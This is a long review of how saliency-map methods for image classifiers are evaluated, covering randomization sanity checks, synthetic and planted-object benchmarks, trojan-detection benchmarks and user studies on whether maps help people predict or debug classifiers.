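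"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses a network with a single filter to explain why saliency maps resemble the output of an edge detector. The network slides the filter over the image, applies a ReLU and sums the results. The gradient for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to positions where the ReLU is active. In an even region, the positions are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same gradient. The gradients differ only near edges, where some positions are active and others are not.

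For example, take a row of pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, which continues evenly on both sides, and a filter with weights (−1, 2, −0.5). The filter's output is positive everywhere except at the third pixel, where it is −1 + 2 − 2.5 = −1.5. The slopes are

$$0.5,\quad 1.5,\quad -1.5,\quad 1,\quad 0.5,\quad 0.5.$$

The map highlights the area around the step from dark to bright, even though the filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that something similar happens in networks with many layers. A classifier may also rely on edges, so a saliency method whose maps look like an edge detector's output isn't faulty unless it highlights the same edges whatever the network has learned.

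### When a random network deserves the same map

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a method hasn't necessarily failed if it produces similar maps for a trained network and a random one. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight. If a random network responds to bright strokes, the correct maps for both networks mark the digit. The same could happen with ImageNet, where most photographs show one object near the centre.

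In their terms, the task confounds the comparison, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the researchers test. They propose averaging the change in the map over several tasks $t$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \Pr(t \mid x)\,\big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big].$$

Here $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The tasks can be artificial, chosen so that trained and random networks should get different maps.

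One of their tasks was to decide whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. For another task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both networks reached 99% accuracy, and the plain gradient and guided backpropagation each highlighted whichever object determined the label.

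They also paired small photographs, so one picture might show an espresso and a baboon, with "espresso" as the label. A ResNet-18's saliency maps highlighted both halves before the network learned this task, but only the espresso afterwards.

These tasks resemble the auditor's problem more than ordinary photographs do, because a horse and a source tag also compete as evidence within one picture. However, the results are example maps, which readers have to judge by eye. They also don't help someone whose own pictures yield the same guided backpropagation map for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld don't claim that guided backpropagation is a good method. They conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they tested passed it on suitable tasks.

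### Random scores pass the test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that scrambling tests and deletion tests rank methods differently. For the deletion test, they replaced the highest-scoring patches in 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP found patches that mattered more to the network than those found by the plain gradient, input times gradient or integrated gradients. The ranking was roughly reversed in the scrambling test, where they reset the network's layers.

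Part of the explanation lies in how the test measures similarity. A common choice is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares small patches of two maps. It multiplies one factor, which compares the average scores in the two patches, by another, which compares their patterns. For patches $p$ and $q$, the second factor is

$$\frac{2\,\text{cov}(p,q) + c}{\text{var}(p) + \text{var}(q) + c},$$

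where cov is the covariance of the scores, var is their variance, and $c$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.05 and $c$ is 0.001. If the covariance is 0.04, this factor is 0.80. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and the factor falls to 0.01. Random scores therefore get close to the best possible result, although they contain no information about the classifier. Gradient maps of deep networks can resemble noise, so some of their success in this test may come from the noise.

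The verdict on Grad-CAM can also depend on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues count it as passing, but by SSIM its ImageNet maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, possibly because Grad-CAM's maps are so smooth.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map *should* keep some of its structure while the lower layers remain trained. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't either, whatever their weights. Skip connections preserve even more of the map's structure. In a ResNet-34, resetting one convolutional layer near the top barely changed the class scores or the LRP map, because most of the signal bypassed that layer.

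Strongly active features also tend to keep dominating the output. Binder and colleagues compare two groups of features that feed into a neuron with random weights. If the groups are equally large and every feature in one is at least five times as active as any in the other, their theorem implies that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one at most about 6% of the time.

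Binder and his co-authors conclude that researchers should use the scrambling test to check whether a map changes at all, not to rank methods that pass. This seems right, though it leaves open how much change is enough. The argument benefits LRP, which Binder and several of the co-authors helped develop. It also can't explain why guided backpropagation's maps stay the same after a complete reset, when no learned features remain. Guided backpropagation may have done well in the deletion test simply because blurring a patch mainly removes edges and texture, so a map of edges could score well. The comparison didn't include an edge detector to test this.

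Passing a scrambling test doesn't show that a map reflects what the model sees, because random scores would also change completely when the layers are reset. Some researchers still interpret a pass this way. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, resets the layers of a vision transformer called HiT and takes the low similarity between the maps before and after as a sign that the maps show what the model really sees.

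### Dogs in bedrooms and synthetic birds

With a scrambled network, we know only that the saliency map should change. We know more about what the map should look like if we plant objects in the images. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them at random places onto scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their dataset has ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 pictures of each combination. None of the original scenes contained any of the ten kinds of object. Every picture is labeled with both its object and its scene, so the same 100,000 pictures can train one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

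For a picture of a dog in a bedroom, a good method should give the dog's pixels higher scores in the object network's map than in the scene network's map. Researchers only need to know which network should give the dog higher scores, not the correct score of any pixel. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes two kinds of measure that Yang and Kim propose, one comparing two models on the same picture and one comparing different pictures.

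Yang and Kim can also vary how informative an object is. If dogs appear in every bamboo forest picture and nowhere else, a dog identifies the scene. If they appear in all the pictures of three scene classes, a dog narrows the choice to three. If they appear in every picture, a dog is no help. A dog's importance should therefore fall as dogs are added to more scene classes.

However, researchers control the data but not what the network learns from them. Dogs that appear equally often in every scene don't help a network classify scenes, but it might still mistake a dog's brown fur for part of a wooden bed. A faithful map would then mark the dog and get a lower score.

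Synthetic pictures make it easier to check what a network uses. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses 50,500 generated pictures of 50 invented bird species. A program can remove a bird's beak, wings, feet, eyes or tail. Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one never turns a bird into another species. The exact pixels belonging to each part are also known.

Researchers can therefore compare a part's score in the map with the change in the classifier's output when that part is removed. This tests the network itself, and a bird without a beak looks less odd than a photograph with a grey hole. It also measures the importance of parts that people can name, which Hesse and colleagues consider closer to how people think than single pixels. However, the images are less realistic than photographs, so a method that works on five clearly separated parts of a cartoon bird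 may do worse on a photograph of a horse in long grass.

### A smiley face that means "bullfrog"

In *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted several trojans in a ResNet-50, an ordinary photograph classifier. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give the wrong answer in response to a trigger. One trojan made the network classify any photograph containing a small smiley face as a bullfrog. Another made it classify photographs containing a green star as orangutans, but only if they showed wallets.

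To plant each of these rules, they pasted a 64 × 64-pixel trigger onto one in 3,000 training pictures and changed the label. They varied the trigger's colours, added noise and blurred its edges so that the network couldn't just learn to detect a sharp border. After two rounds of fine-tuning, each trigger made the network misclassify at least 85% of the intended pictures. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, so an auditor who checked only test accuracy would probably not notice the planted rules.

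The benchmark uses 100 pictures with triggers and 16 saliency methods from a standard software library. The correct map has a score of 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. For a saliency map with scores $a_p$ between −1 and 1, the distance from the correct map is

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{trigger}} \lvert 1 - a_p\rvert + \sum_{p\,\notin\,\text{trigger}} \lvert a_p\rvert\Big],$$

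where $N$ is the number of pixels. Casper and colleagues compared the methods with an edge detector and with a blank map, which gives every pixel a score of zero.

Most methods usually beat the edge detector, but most almost never beat the blank map. Only occlusion beat it frequently. Occlusion, which covers part of the picture and records the change in the output, suits this test well. Covering the smiley face should make the "bullfrog" score drop sharply, while covering anything else should hardly change it. The map should therefore show a compact bright patch, with scores near zero elsewhere. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to perform poorly on very small features, very large ones and sets of features.

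### Why the blank map is hard to beat

A blank map is a very weak baseline because it doesn't indicate where the trigger is. Casper and colleagues point out that a map could beat it by marking a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else. Most methods lost to it, which sounds damning.

But the distance favors the blank map, which is wrong only on the trigger's 4,096 of the 50,176 pixels, or 8.2% of the picture. To do better than the blank map, a map with scores between 0 and 1 must have a higher total score on the trigger than everywhere else combined. A map that puts 45% of its score on the trigger therefore does worse than the blank map, although 45% is more than five times the trigger's share of the picture.

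Two further maps show how much depends on scale:

| Map | Score on the trigger | Score elsewhere | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0.082 |
| Bright on the trigger | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.087 |
| The same map at half strength | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.084 |

The bright map scores the trigger ten times as high as the rest of the picture, so anyone looking at it would find the trigger at once, yet its result is worse than the blank map's. Halving all its scores improves the result, although this changes neither the ranking of the pixels nor how the map looks after the usual rescaling. A network might also recognise the smiley face by its eyes and mouth alone, and then the most faithful map would leave most of the trigger unmarked.

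A later version of the paper uses the correlation between each map and the correct one, which doesn't depend on scale. It no longer includes a blank map, whose correlation is undefined because its scores don't vary. By this measure, occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector, on both a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. The plain gradient, LIME and three other masking methods beat it modestly on average. The saliency methods therefore compare better with the edge detector when measured by distance than by correlation, but occlusion comes first on both measures.

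Casper and colleagues note that trojans tend to create a very strong link between the trigger and the answer, so finding a trojan may be much easier than finding a real fault. The test also makes the task easier by giving the saliency methods pictures that already contain the trigger, which an auditor might not have.

For this reason, the researchers also tested nine methods that synthesise or search for triggers without such pictures. They added trojans triggered by a picture's style, such as a jaguar's spots, or by an ordinary object, such as a fork. In the later version, 100 people per method tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. With any single method, people chose correctly no more than half of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and no method worked for the style triggers. The best methods still did much better than guessing, so methods that don't need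 a suspicious photograph can help people find some planted faults.

### Looking for abnormal networks

Denain and Steinhardt asked whether explanations reveal that a whole network is abnormal in *Auditing Visualizations* (2022). They trained 12 normal ResNet-50s on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting points, and collected 24 abnormal ones. For each photograph, they measured how far the abnormal network's map was from the normal networks' maps, and divided this by the average distance between the normal maps. A method detects an abnormal network if this ratio, averaged over 50 random photographs, is higher than for any of the normal networks.

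The test covered four saliency methods and one kind of synthetic picture, the caricature. A caricature is an image optimised to activate a chosen layer strongly in the same direction as a given photograph does. It shows what the layer responds to in that photograph, so it is a per-example explanation even though it looks like a class image. The table shows how many networks each method detected. The sharpened version of Grad-CAM got the same results as Grad-CAM.

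| What was abnormal | Networks | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Training on stylised pictures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial training | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Hidden trigger | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number in the corner | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred faces in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
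| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods reliably found networks that had been trained very differently, but an ordinary accuracy test could have exposed most of these, because their accuracy was noticeably lower. The methods were much less reliable at finding subtler faults, which matter more to an auditor.

Of the planted features, the class numbers are most like the source tag. Denain and Steinhardt trained four networks with the number of the correct class printed in the bottom right corner of 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the training pictures. Integrated gradients detected all four networks, while Grad-CAM detected one. But integrated gradients missed five of the six networks with hidden triggers, all of which the caricatures detected, so no method was best for both kinds of planted feature.

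No method detected a missing class, which is unsurprising because, with 1,000 classes, 50 random photographs have only about a 5% chance of including even one from a particular class. An auditor has the same problem when none of the horse pictures they examine contains a tag.

Denain and Steinhardt therefore ran another test with 40 ordinary pictures and 40 that should provoke the fault, such as pictures from the missing class. They measured how often a fault-provoking picture had a more unusual explanation than an ordinary one, where guessing would give 50%. For missing classes, most results were still close to chance, though Grad-CAM reached 81% for a breed of spaniel. For hidden triggers, the saliency methods mostly do little better than chance in one version of the paper, but all reach at least 95% in another.

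For the class numbers, integrated gradients scored above 75% when up to half of the training pictures had a number, but only 42% when all of them did. This is surprising, because the network trained only on numbered pictures should depend on the numbers most. A likely reason is that this network also behaves strangely on pictures without a number, so they were not ordinary inputs for it.

Denain and Steinhardt consider their tests easy, because real networks differ from one another in many ways besides their random starting points, and they treat failure as strong evidence that a method isn't sensitive enough. That may be too harsh on the saliency maps. The distance measure, which uses another network's features to imitate human judgements of similarity, compares whole maps and could miss a small bright corner that a person would notice. Individual results also depend on which network supplies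 the features. Guided backpropagation detected four of the six hidden triggers with the original network, but one with a second network and five with a third.

An auditor rarely has a dozen normal networks for comparison. Denain and Steinhardt left to future work explanations that need no photograph, such as class images.

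## Whether the maps help people predict and debug a classifier

The tests so far score saliency maps by computer, but an accurate map doesn't help someone who misreads it. Some researchers have therefore measured whether people with maps predict a classifier's output better, catch more of its mistakes or find its faults. The results depend heavily on the task and on what people without maps see.

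### Predicting the network's answers

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG-16 would report a cat or a horse in a new photograph. For each of 14 photographs, participants saw 12 similar training pictures and the network's result for each. The network had correctly found the animal in six, missed it in three and wrongly reported it in three. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of these 12 pictures. No participant saw a map of the new photograph.

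Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (P = 0.045), a difference of less than one correct answer in 14. Always answering "yes" would have scored 71%, better than either group's average, because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs. Participants tended to assume that the network would be right. They predicted this in 67% of cases, but it was right in only 43%. Even with maps, they correctly predicted only 43.8% of the missed animals and 49.2% of the false reports.

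The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed features they thought the network used, 84% of the features listed with maps were things a map can highlight, such as legs, tails and outlines, compared with 55% without maps. People without maps mentioned background and colour more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that maps may distract people from properties such as contrast and lighting, which can affect the network but have no particular location. Maps were also nearly useless when the network missed an animal, because they showed little evidence for the animal and couldn't show what was lacking.

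Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found larger gains on some tasks. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed results from about 240 for each of three pairs of classes. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the network's predictions and then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without maps. One control group saw no explanations, and another saw maps of what tends to catch the human eye, which contain no information about the network.

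The first network had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second distinguished two families of leaves that laypeople can't easily tell apart. The third was an ordinary ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows average accuracy over the three rounds:

| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
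| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Uninformative map | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Input times gradient | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. The uninformative maps improved accuracy little or not at all, so the gains can't come merely from people paying more attention when they see a heat map.

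The husky network is an easy case because its shortcut, snow, covers a large area and anyone can recognise it. With the foxes, a person who learns that the ears mattered still doesn't know which ear shape counts as a kit fox. Colin and colleagues found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This fits the distinction between "where" and "what", though three pairs of classes are too few to establish a general rule.

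A map of "kit fox" may also fail to show why the network chose one class over another. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that users often want to know this, which most maps aren't designed to show. They propose automatic tests for contrastive maps, but only an experiment with people could show whether such maps would help in the fox example.

Colin and colleagues also compared how useful the methods were with how well they did in a deletion test. Methods that did better in the test were no more useful to people, and may have been slightly less so. A good deletion score is therefore a poor reason to expect a map to help anyone. Given the problems with deletion tests, though, this result doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant.

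### Deciding whether to accept an answer

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether saliency maps help people tell if a classifier's answer is right. They showed 320 laypeople photographs with a ResNet-34's label and confidence score, and asked them to judge whether each label was correct. Some participants also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most support the class. Others saw a map from a program that finds the main object without using the classifier, or the three most similar training pictures of the predicted class.

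The network classified a third of the photographs correctly and another third incorrectly. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the network misclassify them.

| Information besides label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Main object, ignoring the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
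| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the similar pictures helped significantly more than Grad-CAM or the main-object map, and the three kinds of map didn't differ significantly from one another. On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and the similar pictures both made people significantly less accurate than they were with the confidence score alone.

The images behind these figures include far more classifier mistakes than a user would normally see, so Nguyen and colleagues also calculated accuracy without the adversarial images, weighting the others by how often they occur. On ImageNet, a program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People with only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people with maps reached up to 88.8%. But people given the map that ignored the classifier also beat the program by at least about 6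 points, so much of the benefit may come from pointing out the object. On dog breeds, people with maps did worse than the program's 81.1%, while people shown similar pictures reached 82.9%, although similar pictures had misled people about adversarial dog images.

Eleven machine learning researchers also did the ImageNet task. The six who saw similar pictures were right 76.7% of the time and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps 68.0%, but these groups are too small for a reliable comparison. How well a map located the object correlated only weakly, at most 0.22, with whether people judged the label correctly.

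This task tests knowledge of dogs as well as understanding of the classifier. Even if a perfectly faithful map showed that the network relied on a dog's ears, a layperson wouldn't know whether those ears belonged to the breed the network named.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) avoided some of this by hiding the class names. They tested Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be interpretable, with 950 participants in groups of 50. In one task, participants saw a bird photograph with a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. Those shown Grad-CAM accepted 72% of the correct predictions, but also 67% of the wrong ones.

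Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust even incorrect predictions. But they compared the results with chance rather than with a group that saw no explanations, so they can't show that the maps caused the trust. The participants who predicted the network's answers for cats and horses were also overconfident in the network, and half of them had no maps. The small gap between 72% and 67% is better evidence that the maps hardly helped people spot mistakes.

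In another task, people saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct. They were right 71% of the time when the network was right but only 26% of the time when it was wrong, which is about chance. When asked instead which class the network had predicted, they answered correctly 54% of the time even when the network was wrong. So the maps gave people some idea of what the network had predicted, but not of whether the prediction was correct. On ImageNet, people chose the correct class 51% of the time when the network was right and 30% when it was wrong.

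Some networks compare a new image with prototypes, which are patches of training pictures. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for presenting prototypes differently from how the networks use them and for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales. This criticism matters less for the choice between four Grad-CAM maps.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

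Several recent user studies did not test whether maps help people predict or debug a classifier. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people named an object after seeing a heat map and a masked picture. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at maps of pictures with at least two objects and guessed which object each map was meant to mark. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether gradient maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) had people mark the relevant parts of artworks and rank seven maps of each.

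These studies mainly test how plausible the maps are, so an unfaithful map could do well in all of them.

Two other studies come closer to measuring how people use explanations. In *SketchXplain* (2026), ten people without clinical training thought aloud while using maps and sketches to identify possible melanomas. *EPIC* (2025) tested prototype-based explanations and reports that they helped people understand predictions better than chance. Like HIVE, it compared people's performance with random guessing, which can't show how much the explanations added.

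*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) has a more useful design. Participants learn to predict a simulated AI's behavior from heat maps that overlap with the true evidence by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. This can separate the effect of a map's correctness from the effect of seeing any map, which the photograph studies couldn't do because nobody knew how correct their maps were. But the data are time series, so the results may not apply to photographs. None of these studies gives a strong reason to reconsider the mixed results of the earlier ones.

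### A shortcut that nobody has mentioned

An auditor may have to find a fault without knowing what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The researchers asked them whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some classifiers relied on a planted shortcut and others were sound. The researchers told only one group about possible shortcuts.

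Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. The table shows their median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

| Explanation | Sound, not told | Faulty, not told | Sound, told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
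| Influential pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for people who hadn't been told about shortcuts, because a rating of 3 doesn't amount to rejecting the classifier. That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to deploy a classifier, but the ratings also suggest that the maps helped somewhat. Among participants who hadn't been told, those with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty classifier a point lower than the sound one, while those without explanations rated the two equally. Such doubt may lead an auditor to investigate further, but the study didn't measure this.

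The study also ran images containing a planted tag through networks that relied on the tag and networks that ignored it. It then computed how similar each saliency map was to a map marking only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For dog photographs, SmoothGrad averaged 0.76 for networks that used the tag and 0.73 for those that didn't. The plain gradient did worse, averaging 0.71 and 0.76, so its maps were closer to the tag-only map when the network ignored the tag. For hand X-rays, SmoothGrad's scores were further apart, at 0.66 and 0.53.

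The similarity measure was SSIM, and large empty areas in both maps may have inflated all these figures. Even so, a bright tag in a map is weak evidence that the network relies on the tag. The maps also did not reveal a shortcut based on blurred backgrounds, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) claims more optimistically in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing kinds of explanation on this task. Such a score can show that an explanation contains a trace of a shortcut, but not that a person would notice it.

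### Would test pictures do just as well?

Casper, who led the planted-trigger benchmark, argues that attribution maps, even accurate ones, aren't equipped to be very useful to engineers. A map shows only what mattered in one input, so it gives little information about how the network will treat very different inputs. On this view, a map also reveals little about the inputs at hand that an engineer couldn't learn by running the network on many test pictures and looking for features that go with particular answers. Methods that synthesise triggers at least have a chance of finding faults that the test pictures don't reveal.

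Casper knew of no study that compared using maps with just examining examples. But the two prediction experiments come close, because the people without maps saw the same pictures and network answers as everyone else. For huskies and wolves, people with only the examples reached 63% in the last round, while those who had studied Grad-CAM maps reached 84%. Both groups could see the snow, but the maps made it much easier to realise that the background mattered. The maps helped little for cats and horses, and did not help for foxes.

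However, these participants saw only 12 or 15 examples at a time. An engineer with thousands of test pictures and a day to sort them might find the snow without any maps. The experiments therefore suggest that maps help when time is short, but they don't show that people couldn't find the same faults by inspection. The study of similar training pictures gives Casper's view some further support, although its participants were judging single answers rather than looking for faults.

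In real cases, maps have drawn researchers' attention to the padding around aeroplane pictures, the printed characters on chest X-rays and the source tag on horse photographs. A careful engineer could in principle have noticed any of these in the pictures alone, but sorting the horse photographs without maps didn't reveal the tag.

However, these are successes the methods' developers chose to report. Nobody counted the shortcuts the same maps missed, or gave another team the same time with only the test pictures. In each case, the pictures also had to contain the fault already, as Casper argues.

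### Do global explanations help people more?

Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend combining maps with a global measure, such as how strongly a nose affects the "cat" score, because people can't infer such effects from a few maps. The suggestion is sensible, but they didn't test it, and HIVE left out methods that give global explanations of already trained networks.

The most direct evidence in favour comes from the shortcut study. Only people who used TCAV and had been told about possible shortcuts gave the faulty classifier a median rating below 3. But they also rated the sound classifier only 3, so the gap was one point, the same as with SmoothGrad. TCAV also works only for shortcuts that someone already suspects. Its one clear advantage in the automated tests was that it was less likely than the maps to indicate that a sound network relied on the tag.

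The experiment with CRAFT's concepts used the same kinds of picture as Colin and colleagues' experiment. On the pictures of huskies and wolves, global concepts alone made people 1.38 times as accurate as no explanation, while Grad-CAM maps made them 1.34 times as accurate in the earlier experiment. This difference is too small to mean much, especially between two separate experiments. People did better when they also saw concept maps, which suggests that the two kinds of explanation work better together.

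By contrast, Schrouff and colleagues found that global concept scores alone didn't help people predict a zebra classifier's behavior, but adding scores for each picture did. In the sparse classifier study, annotators predicted the classifier's behavior from its features much better than chance, but no group used saliency maps. *VITAL* (2025) tests whether synthetic images help people predict how covering part of a picture changes a unit's activity, but it only compares ways of making such images. The case that global explanations help people more than maps of single pictures therefore rests on a few indirect comparisons that don't agree.
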